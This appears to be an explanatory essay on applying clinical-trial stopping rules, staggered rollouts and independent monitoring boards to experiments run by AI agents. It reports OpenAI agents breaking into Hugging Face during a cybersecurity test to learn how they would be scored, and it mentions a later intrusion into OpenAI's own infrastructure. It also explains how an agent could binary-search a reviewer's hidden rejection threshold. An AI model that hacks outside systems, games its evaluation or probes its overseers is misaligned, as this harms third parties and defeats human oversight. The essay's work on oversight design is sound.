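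The first three rows need no comparison between groups because they cover harms to a particular person, which the service has no right to trade for other people's convenience. An allergic reaction is unacceptable even if 200 other customers were pleased with their pasta. The third row is deliberately broad because nobody can list every way a substitute might hurt someone.

Refund requests are a different sort of harm, because an unwanted tin of beans is a nuisance and customers who get a few may still prefer substitution overall. Across five equally spaced looks at the data, the threshold of 2.12 gives each of the two statistical rules a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The final test for benefit allows only a 2.5 percent chance of a false positive in the favourable direction, so pausing for harm requires less evidence than declaring success.

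A small experiment can miss a real harm, so the service should not adopt substitution merely because there was no statistically significant rise in refund requests. It should also require the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise to be below 1 percentage point. If 4 percent of customers now request refunds, the observed rise would have to be less than about half a percentage point.

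The agent can trigger any of these pauses but cannot lift them. It also cannot decide that an illness was unrelated, change the 1-point limit or move a harm from one row to another.

At the first look, with 2,500 customers in each group, 132 refund requests against 100 would be enough to pause enrolment. The reviewer might find that most of the extra requests involved one brand of oat milk, remove it from the list of substitutes and let the experiment resume. But if one of the 132 came from a customer with a registered nut allergy who had received satay sauce, substitution would stay off, however high repeat orders were.

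## Limiting exposure when harm can outrun review

The grocery service's software could switch off substitutions within seconds of a report of an allergic reaction, while a monitoring board would need time to arrange a meeting. For this reason, FDA suggests pauses before dose increases when a trial is too short for ordinary board meetings. It also suggests using one or more independent monitors, who can act faster than a committee.

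Pausing slows an experiment to the pace of its reviewers, while using a single monitor speeds up the review. An operator can do both and can also let software make the decision. Simple arithmetic shows how much each option helps.

### Exposure before a halt

The number of people a harmful experiment reaches before it stops is

exposure before a halt = rate of exposure × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

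Suppose an agent's new checkout page reaches 1,000 new users a minute, and monitoring detects a problem after 30 minutes. If a board then takes two days to decide whether to halt the page, it will have reached about 2.9 million users. If software halts the page within a minute of detection, it will have reached at most 31,000. An even faster halt would spare at most 1,000 of them, because the other 30,000 arrived before the problem was detected.

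Slowing the experiment to 10 users a minute seems to cut the 31,000 to 310. It does if the harm reliably shows up after half an hour, however few people see the page. But some harms are visible only as a difference in rates. If it takes 30,000 users to tell a small rise in abandoned orders from chance, the slower experiment will need 50 hours to find it. For harms like this, a more useful version of the formula is

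exposure = people needed to detect the harm + rate × (delay before the harm appears + time to decide + time to stop)

| Users a minute | Who decides | Time to detect | Time to decide and stop | Users exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Board | 30 minutes | 2 days | 2,910,000 |
| 1,000 | Software | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 31,000 |
| 10 | Board | 50 hours | 2 days | 58,800 |
| 10 | Software | 50 hours | 1 minute | 30,010 |

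Going slowly helps a lot when people make the decisions, but hardly at all when software does. It also helps when harm is slow to appear, which was the problem in a London drug trial.

### Six doses in an hour

On 13 March 2006, a research unit at Northwick Park Hospital gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells and that nobody had taken before. Two other volunteers received a placebo. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 08:00 and the sixth at 09:00, with an average of 12 minutes between doses. Symptoms began one to two hours after each dose, and by midnight all six men given the drug needed intensive care.

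TGN1412 caused a cytokine storm, in which immune cells flood the body with the chemicals they use to signal each other. *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006) reported that all six men had multiorgan failure, and the review *Living in LALA land?* reported that some suffered permanent injury. The sixth man had probably already had his dose by the time the first felt ill, so even an instant decision to stop would have come too late.

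The trial was designed to test four doses in 32 people, eight at a time, and its safety monitoring board had to approve each dose increase after at least 14 days of observation. This protected the 24 people in the later groups but not the six who received the drug in the first group.

The trial's reviewers knew about the danger. An immunologist writing on the sponsor's notepaper had told the ethics committee that such a reaction was unlikely but that nobody could completely rule it out. The committee asked how the sponsor had set its high payments to volunteers and wanted a simpler information sheet. Neither the committee nor the drug regulator's medical assessor questioned the plan to dose eight people within two hours. The Royal Statistical Society found no compelling reason to treat people together beyond speed, cost, convenience and slightly less variable measurements.

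Its report also shows that a significance test adds little in such a case. All six people on the drug reacted and neither person on the placebo did, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.036. That is modest evidence, but nobody doubted that the drug was responsible, because healthy people given a placebo almost never become so ill, let alone all within hours. If the staff had waited to see how the first person reacted before dosing the next, that one case would have been enough to stop the trial.

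The Society therefore recommended a "proper interval" between people, long enough for problems to emerge before the next dose. The protocol should justify the interval and say how long laboratory results will take. The added delay is fairly small. A trial with six pairs of volunteers, with one person in each pair on the drug and one on a placebo, needs five intervals. If each lasts a day, the trial takes five days longer.

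A government inquiry led by Gordon Duff reached much the same conclusion. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the inquiry advised giving the first dose of a higher-risk drug to only one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. Europe's first guideline on such trials followed in 2007.

Applied Clinical Trials reported that a French trial in January 2016 left one volunteer dead and five others in hospital. French government inspectors later criticised the research unit for giving other volunteers their next dose the morning after the first man went to hospital, without checking on his condition. The problem was detected quickly, but that information did not inform the decision to continue dosing.

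The European Medicines Agency (EMA) revised its guideline in 2017 and now expects one person to receive the drug before the rest of the group at every dose level, not just the first. Someone must review that person's results before the others receive the drug. For healthy volunteers, the trial's rules should require dosing to stop immediately after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe reactions in two people in the same group. The sponsor must also warn investigators and participants about serious reactions before the next planned dose.

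A protocol can let the sponsor extend a review if the data look worrying, but shortening one always requires a formal amendment. The plan for the refund experiment similarly lets the agent slow enrolment but requires it to get approval to speed enrolment up.

TGN1412 harmed everyone who received it, so treating one person first would probably have spared five of the men in the London trial. If it had harmed only one person in ten, the first volunteer would probably have been unharmed, and the staff would then have treated the others.

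### What a run of good results can prove

If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the upper 95 percent bound on the true rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule assumes that harm occurs independently in each case with the same probability p. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

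In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how supervision loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot tests how much supervision the AI needs, although the AI itself treats patients rather than experimenting on them.

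If the physician finds no dangerous prescription among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. If there are none among the first 500, it could be as high as 0.6 percent, or 1 in 167. An AI that wrote a dangerous prescription for 1 patient in 200 would have a 61 percent chance of writing none for the first 100 patients and an 8 percent chance of writing none for the first 500.

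The stages also differ in how many people an error can reach. While the physician approves every prescription, an error the physician catches harms nobody. When the physician reviews prescriptions afterward, the patient may already have started the treatment, and so may others. When the physician checks only a weekly sample, a dangerous error can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, 1 in 200 of them is dangerous, and the physician checks 50. Each sample has a 22 percent chance of including a dangerous one. On average, the physician would take four or five weeks to find the first, and by then more than 20 patients would have had a dangerous prescription.

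All these figures assume that the physician can recognise a bad prescription by reading it. Some harms would leave no trace there:

- A patient may describe a rash as acne when it is something else, or not mention a pregnancy. The prescription would look perfectly sensible.
- Many acne creams irritate the skin, so irritation alone does not show that the AI chose badly. Someone would have to compare its patients with a doctor's.
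- A severe allergic reaction that strikes 1 patient in 100,000 would probably not appear in the pilot at all. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one, the pilot would need 300,000 patients.
- A treatment may stop working, or leave a scar, months after the physician has approved it.

A clean record also says little about unusual patients. If only five of the first 100 had very sensitive skin, five good results would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 45 percent in people like them. (The rule of three gives 60 percent, but it is inaccurate for groups this small.)

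Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and this limit probably protects patients more than counting good outcomes does. The AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes birth defects, so its worst mistakes should be much milder than a doctor's could be. The limit works from the first patient, whereas hundreds of patients must be treated before a count of good outcomes can rule out even fairly common harms.

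### Rollouts, rate limits and rollbacks

Canary releases like AgentX's are the software version of staggered dosing, and the rule of three can be used to estimate how large they need to be. The company needs about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. A canary group of 1,000 can easily miss harms rarer than 1 in 333. Duration matters too, because a release that lasts an hour will miss any harm that takes a day to appear, however many people are in it.

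Other measures reduce different parts of the exposure formula.

| Measure | What it reduces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Canary release | People reached before the first review | Rare or slow harms |
| Rate limit | People reached while others investigate and decide | Harms that nobody is looking for |
| Automatic halt and rollback | Time to decide and stop | Harms the software does not measure, or cannot reverse |
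| Check before each action | Known errors, before they reach anyone | Errors that the designers did not foresee |

Companies can combine these measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a "containment ladder" that IBM has proposed for AI agents. It starts by limiting how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown. An operator is more likely to use the milder steps promptly, because using them by mistake does less harm.

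The halt has to work without the agent's cooperation. Casper and colleagues recommend putting shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning, where it cannot tamper with them, and monitoring the agent by means other than its own reports. They also want clinical-trial methods used to test AI's effects on mental health in the real world, with a cautious, graduated rollout.

### Google's check before each physical action

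*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, software from Google that checks an AI agent's commands to the robots in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles liquids and biological samples. VERID maintains a digital model of the bench, including the volume of liquid in each well, the position of each lid and the supply of pipette tips. The agent writes its experiment as a series of command blocks. Before the robots carry out a block, VERID runs it on a copy of the model and rejects it if it would cause an error, such as pipetting into a covered plate or drawing air from an empty well.

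In one test, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye at once. VERID rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent then switched to seven tips for mixing. A check before each action reduces exposure to zero for errors that the model covers, like this one.

But the workaround caused a new problem. After the run, the eighth channel seemed to deliver 28 to 47 percent less dye than it should. The agent ran further tests and found that the eighth channel was accurate. The other seven tips had picked up a coating of dye while mixing the trough and carried the extra into their samples. VERID's model could not predict this because it tracked volumes and positions but not the film of liquid inside a tip.

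Another experiment passed the simulation but failed on the bench. The agent was supposed to halve the concentration of several dyes at each step in a series, but most fell by a factor of only 1.4 or 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person watching the video found that dense dye was collecting at the bottom of the wells, where the pipette tips picked it up again, and that some tips were blocked because they pressed against the floor of the well.

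These mistakes wasted some food colouring and water, the only materials in the published tests. Discovering a mistake afterwards would be much worse with an infectious sample. Delley and colleagues plan to add screening for dangerous DNA and RNA, which the present checks lack. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that Google considers the system a research prototype, and that scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

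张 also describes a search for molecules that bind to myoglobin, a muscle protein. The system identified one molecule as an improvement, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. VERID's equipment checks, like the A-Lab's halting rule, could not have caught that mistake.

A check also has to be compulsory to be fully effective. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes a system from the University of California, Los Angeles, that uses a webcam to check whether people have set up the robot's bench correctly. The check typically takes two to four seconds, fast enough to use before every run. But the system cannot block a run, so it protects the experiment only if the operator looks at the result and acts on it.

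### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Events at Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, showed in 2012 the harm fast software can do when nothing stops it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described these events in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's order router, which sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, ran on eight servers. A technician installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still held old code for an abandoned function called Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and it kept sending trades without registering that the orders had already been filled.

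In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight failed to control any term in the exposure formula. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The firm had no procedure for such an emergency, so staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers started running Power Peg too.

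Knight already had a suitable limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but no software enforced it. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second. An enforced limit would have stopped the trading before anyone understood what was wrong, and probably before anyone noticed.

An operator can copy this idea by capping how many people an experiment may reach, or how much money it may move, before a person approves more. The operator can set the cap without predicting what might go wrong. A cap on people is harder to set than a cap on money because a trading firm can count its losses immediately, while a shop may not know for weeks which customers it has hurt.

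### False alarms and dangerous halts

False alarms are a bigger problem when software checks every minute. Suppose 1,000 users see the checkout page each minute, and 20 of them normally get an error. If the software halts the experiment whenever 34 or more users get an error in a single minute, chance alone will cause three or four false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 45 cuts this to about one every two and a half years. But if the error rate does double, the software will take about four minutes on average to halt the experiment instead of one, exposing roughly 3,000 more people.

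These figures assume that errors are independent and occur at a steady rate, which is rarely true of real errors. For example, a bank's payment system may fail for ten minutes and affect users of both the old page and the new one. Comparing the two pages at the same moment avoids most false alarms of this kind.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much each halt disrupts the experiment. VERID reduces the disruption by keeping a record of the state of the bench. When a communication failure interrupted one run on the fourth dye, the agent resumed from that point without repeating the first three. If an experiment has to start again after every pause, its operator has a reason to set the alarm thresholds too high or switch off the alarm.

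Stopping can be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the emergency button on an escalator as an example. Anyone may press it, but a sudden stop can throw people off their feet. Failing to stop can be worse. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

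A halt can also interrupt software halfway through a task. Suppose the grocery service's agent cancels a customer's voucher and then issues a cash refund. If the experiment stops between the two steps, the customer gets neither. The operator should let transactions in progress finish and block only new ones, unless the transactions themselves are causing the harm. The operator should also practise the halt before the experiment starts. Knight's staff had to work out how to stop their router while it was losing millions of dollars a minute.

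Doctors can sometimes design a treatment to be easier to stop. The EMA suggests giving some new drugs as a slow infusion instead of a single injection, so that staff can cut off the dose if the patient starts to react. An agent could similarly pay refunds in small batches instead of sending 10,000 at once, so that staff can stop the rest if the first ones are wrong.

### Harm that comes late or cannot be undone

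Rolling back a web page does not recover a deleted photograph, unsend an email, or help someone who missed a rent payment because of a double charge. Casper and colleagues describe proposals for "undo stacks," which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. These are useful when each action can be undone, such as adding a discount. For actions that can't be undone, the operator needs a check beforehand, and possibly a person to approve each one.

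Halting quickly also doesn't help when harms appear late. In the refund experiment, an agent could enrol every customer before the first 28-day result came in. The operator could instead enrol a first batch of customers, wait for their 28-day results, and then decide whether to continue.

The wait has to be long enough for the slowest harm the operator is worried about to appear, and the operator may have to guess how long that is. EMA gives the example of a trial that requires 48 hours of safety data before raising the dose, but in which a serious problem appears after seven days. It recommends reviewing the results from all the earlier groups each time, not just the latest, so that late problems can be taken into account. An operator can do this too if it keeps a record of who saw which version. Without that record, it couldn't connect a late complaint to the experiment or warn the other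 people affected.

### Laws about stopping AI

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. An official Chinese safety framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act.

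Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve and when the system may restart. An online shop's refund experiment would probably not count as high-risk under the European law in any case.

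Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that in about 80 percent of them nobody stopped the system. Two language models from different companies classified the incidents independently, using a protocol Perez fixed in advance. The true share may well be lower, because a system that someone stops quickly may never cause an incident worth reporting. The reasons nobody stopped the system are more informative than the overall share. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agent, they usually lacked the technical means. For economic and informational harms, the usual gap was legal authority or an institution to use it.

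Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent. Authorities would gain emergency powers over the infrastructure that agents run on, and supervisors and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need. The proposal also includes fallbacks for when a stop fails.

Emergency powers would not help much with the checkout page, since no regulator could act before it had reached hundreds of thousands of people. They are better suited to a system that an operator refuses to switch off. For fast experiments, the duty to build in a way to stop the system beforehand matters more, particularly a way to stop only part of it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its AI models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it had to withdraw the models from everyone.

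Restarting also needs rules, which drug trials already have. Under EMA's guideline, each stopping rule must state whether the halt is temporary or final. Dosing can resume without a formal amendment only if a review finds that the case meets conditions already set in the protocol. An agent's operator could likewise write down, for each halting rule, whether the halt is temporary or final and what a review must find before the experiment can resume. The operator should do this before anyone has a reason to want the experiment running again.

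## Independent review of interim results

When a halting rule pauses an experiment, somebody has to judge whether the experiment meets the conditions for restarting. The operator usually wants it running again and the agent is trying to improve a metric, so neither should decide. Clinical trials give this job to a monitoring board. The board is independent because its members have no stake in the result, see the data directly, and have enough authority that the sponsor can't easily ignore their advice.

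A board needs honest members, access to the data, and the authority to act. Even honest members can only repeat what the sponsor tells them if they can't see the data, and they can do little about a problem they find there if they have no authority.

### Members with nothing to gain

The sponsor usually appoints the board, sometimes through a steering committee that helps run the trial. FDA expects most members to be doctors who know the disease or people with trial experience, and wants a statistician among them. It suggests adding an ethicist when the risks are unusually high. *Data Monitoring for the Chinese Clinical Trials of Remdesivir* describes a fairly typical board for two Chinese trials of the antiviral drug in early 2020, with two medical experts, two statisticians and an epidemiologist.

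Members should have no financial tie to the sponsor's direct competitors either, since a competitor's consultant might gain if the trial stopped. FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views on the treatment. A cardiologist who had spent ten years urging colleagues to suppress extra heartbeats would have been a poor choice for CAST's board, even with no financial interest in a drug company.

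These rules would exclude nearly everyone who understands the subject if they were applied too strictly. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a partnership that FDA and Duke University founded, recommends a compromise (CTTI, 2025). Members can serve despite a minor connection if they disclose it, such as having sat on a board for another of the sponsor's products several years earlier. They report any new ties at each meeting and may have to resign because of them.

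The rules still allow one conflict of interest. The sponsor chooses and pays the board members, so a member who hopes for more board work has a reason to please the sponsor.

### Who sees the results

A separate statistician prepares the comparison between groups and presents it to the board. FDA wants this person to be independent of the sponsor and to have no part in changing the trial. CTTI recommends sending the data to the statistician on a regular schedule, not only before meetings. The board can then ask for an extra analysis or meeting without telling the sponsor. This matters because a request can reveal something about the interim results, for example if the board asks for a second analysis of strokes.

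Board meetings usually have an open session and a closed one. In the open session, the sponsor can discuss recruitment, dropouts and late paperwork. Only the members and the statistician attend the closed session, where they compare results between treatment groups. Afterwards the board often sends the sponsor a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. If it recommends a change, it should reveal only the data the sponsor needs to make a decision.

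This secrecy keeps early results from changing how the trial is run. Suppose the heart tablet looks slightly better than the placebo after a year, by chance. Doctors who heard about it might stop enrolling their sickest patients, because half of them would get the placebo. The sponsor might want to change the primary outcome to whichever measure looked best. FDA treats results as unblinded even if the treatment groups are labeled only "A" and "B", which is how CAST's board first saw its data.

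Boards sometimes keep results from regulators too. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* describes a dispute over an antibody treatment for Covid-19. In October 2020 the board of another trial of the same treatment advised pausing recruitment of the sickest patients. RECOVERY's board reviewed its own data six days later and recommended continuing. The UK regulator repeatedly asked for the unblinded results behind that recommendation. The board refused but supplied a list of the outcomes it had reviewed and the number of deaths in both groups combined, which the regulator eventually accepted.

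The regulator had to trust the board's judgment, which is easier when the members have no stake in the result. The chairs of the two boards had also spoken confidentially, so RECOVERY's board had more than its own data to rely on.

### Advice, decisions and the charter

The sponsor can overrule the board, but CTTI recommends that it first try to reach agreement. If that fails, the sponsor should send its decision to regulators and ethics committees, along with its reasons and the board's written recommendation. These bodies can act on their own view of the dispute, including by stopping the trial.

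The board's charter sets out who the members are, when they meet, what data they see, who may attend each session, how they reach a recommendation and what happens if the sponsor disagrees. CTTI wants the board and the sponsor to agree to it before the first patient enrols. The remdesivir board approved its charter about a week after the trials started, in the middle of an epidemic, so urgency is a weak reason for not having one.

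A charter also limits the board. Board members shouldn't redesign the trial after seeing unblinded results, for the same reason the sponsor shouldn't.

*The BRAIN TRIAL* describes a serious failure of these protections in a trial of anatibant, a drug for head injuries. After reviewing data on 140 patients, the board was worried about safety, and on 1 November 2007 it disclosed some unblinded results to the steering committee. By then 228 patients had joined, and the committee suspended recruitment so that the board could review data on all of them.

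The review did not happen for seven months. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which was coordinating the trial, was in a legal dispute with the drug company Xytis. The School did not receive all the trial's data or all the information on serious adverse events. A court injunction barred the board from recommending that the trial end. Meanwhile, the sponsor got the randomisation code from the drug's packager and ran three unblinded analyses of its own.

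In March 2008 the court dismissed all claims against the School and lifted the injunctions. The board finally saw the data in June and recommended that recruitment resume, but the trial lost its funding and ended. Recruitment had stopped before the dispute went to court, so no new patients joined during the dispute. An operator could similarly make it a rule to keep an experiment paused while it and its reviewers disagree about safety.

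### AstraZeneca's 79 percent

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) announced that the company's vaccine was 79 percent effective at preventing symptomatic illness, based on an interim analysis of a large US trial. Late that day, the trial's monitoring board told the company and two federal agencies that it was concerned about the announcement.

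The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, one of those agencies, made the complaint public shortly after midnight. In a statement reproduced in American Pharmaceutical Review's *NIH Releases Statement on AstraZeneca Vaccine*, it said the company might have used "outdated information" that gave an "incomplete view of the efficacy data." It urged AstraZeneca to work with the board and publish up-to-date figures quickly. National Geographic called the disclosure a highly unusual departure from a normally confidential process.

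The New York Times then obtained the board's letter to the company. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reports that the board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69 to 74 percent. It describes the letter as accusing AstraZeneca of deliberately misleading the public, which goes further than the institute's statement.

AstraZeneca replied that it had reported a planned interim analysis of data up to 17 February and would release newer results within 48 hours, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 25 March it announced an efficacy of 76 percent. PharmTech's *AstraZeneca confirms vaccine efficacy with Phase III primary analysis* (2021) reports 190 cases in this primary analysis, 49 more than in the interim one. AstraZeneca and its partner, the University of Oxford (2021), described the two results as consistent.

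They were statistically consistent. The trial gave the vaccine to two people for every one on placebo, so we can estimate that about 20 of the 49 added cases were in vaccinated people and 29 in people on placebo. That implies an efficacy of about 66 percent in the newer cases. Chance could easily explain the drop from 79 percent, since 49 cases are too few to measure efficacy precisely.

Both sides had a reasonable case. AstraZeneca had followed its plan, and choosing a cut-off date after seeing the results would have been much more suspect. But the cut-off was almost five weeks old when the company announced the result, and the board had seen that newer cases made the vaccine look less effective. Readers of the headline would have taken 79 percent as the current figure. The final result was 3 points below the company's number and 2 points above the top of the board's range.

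The public rebuke, issued at midnight over a few percentage points, may also have put some people off having the vaccine. *NIAID expresses concern over AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine data* (Whooley, 2021) reports that Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, called the episode an "unforced error." CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reports that he also thought the vaccine was probably very good.

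The board could not itself correct the announcement. Its complaint was effective because it had seen newer data than the company had published and could take the matter to a federal institute that was willing to speak publicly. A reviewer who works for an operator and reports only to its managers would have no outside body to turn to. The operator could avoid this kind of dispute by letting its reviewers check any announcement about a running experiment before it goes out.

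### What to keep from the agent

An agent that optimises step by step can't be blinded to interim results. This is the most basic difference between a trial and an agent's experiment, but it applies to fewer experiments than it might seem. The refund and substitution experiments each compare two fixed options, so the agent doesn't need to see their interim results, just as a doctor in a drug trial doesn't.

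Suppose instead that the grocery service's agent redesigns the checkout page every day to raise orders. The agent has to know how many orders each version produced, but the operator can still withhold other information from it.

| Information or power | What the agent gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Orders on each version | Everything, each day | It can't choose the next version without them |
| Orders from visitors set aside for the final test | Nothing until the verdict | The agent can't tune the page to data it hasn't seen |
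| Refunds and complaints on each version | "Allowed" or "rejected" | The agent might learn to suppress complaints instead of causing fewer |
| Analysis code and outcome definitions | Permission to read them | The agent shouldn't be able to improve a result by redefining it |
| Decisions on what counts as a complaint | No part in them | Whoever labels a case shouldn't gain from the label |

Trials already divide up information in similar ways. A separate committee often decides whether a patient's chest pain counts as a heart attack, and its members don't know which treatment the patient received. The FDA says staff who review adverse events across a drug's trials may see which treatment the affected patients got, but shouldn't see whether the drug is working. An adaptive trial may have its own committee to apply the planned changes. That committee shouldn't look through the results for other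 things to change.

The case for hiding refunds and complaints is weaker than the case for hiding the final test. An agent that can't see complaints can't learn to avoid causing them. It might propose pre-ticking the weekly delivery box, get a rejection, and then propose pre-ticking a different box. The reviewer could reject the whole category of change and explain why, so that the agent learns what to avoid without getting a number to optimize.

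An agent can learn from even one-word answers from a reviewer. Suppose the agent can adjust how pushy a discount banner is on a scale of 1,000 steps, and the reviewer rejects anything past a secret point. The agent can find that point in ten tries by always testing the middle of the remaining range, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Random variation in the complaints would slow the agent down, but the operator should still limit how many answers it gets, and should use the visitors set aside for the final test only once.

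The agent also must not be able to access information the operator hides from it. In the incident described next, OpenAI's agents went to great lengths to find out how a test would score them.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research organisation, did the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and is unusually frank about the terms they worked under.

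METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits. It also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Their access was substantial but depended on OpenAI. The visit was supposed to last two days, but after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and ended with about 1,300. To check that the set was nearly complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent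 of the relevant messages. Tracing a random sample in this way is a good test for any reviewer who has to accept data from the organisation under review.

But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

METR's authority was the weakest part of the review. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, and a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and in return METR could state publicly whether the redactions mattered. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the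 report noted otherwise.

A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense" because future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. That seems too harsh, since the report documents conduct that was very embarrassing for OpenAI. But the commenter is right that the arrangement relied on goodwill. As Platformer pointed out, nothing obliged OpenAI to make so much detail public.

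Companies can offer outside reviewers better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide what non-public evidence METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report* disclosed, but they had no editorial control over it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and examine the training data.

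Even if the terms were good, METR arrived more than two weeks after the attack. A monitoring board would have been reading results during the five days when the agents were organising the attack.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and another advisory body, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

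*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what information was involved.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak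 openly.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A trial sponsor could also have good reason to dismiss an employee who passed confidential results to an outsider, even if the employee meant well.

The dispute does show the risk of letting a reviewer's access depend on individual employees. In a trial, the charter specifies who gives the board its data, and a separate statistician delivers the data on schedule. Nobody has to decide whether a table is too sensitive to send, or worry that they could be fired for sending it. An operator could likewise write down what its reviewers will receive, who will send it, and which employees may answer questions freely. If a dispute arose, both sides could at least consult the same document.

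### Auditing companies and monitoring experiments

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stronger outside review of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would see confidential material, including model internals and records of how the company makes decisions.

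Some of the proposed safeguards resemble the rules for monitoring boards. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors, as one already does in US accounting. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so they have some stake in the idea.

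Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

| | Monitoring board | METR at OpenAI | Proposed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | While the trial runs | After the incident | At intervals, after major changes, and through continuous automated checks |
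| Data | All results, by group | What OpenAI supplied, partly on request | Confidential records, model internals and staff interviews |
| Questions | In a charter, before patients enrol | Seven, agreed after the incident | Auditors choose their methods and can adjust the scope |
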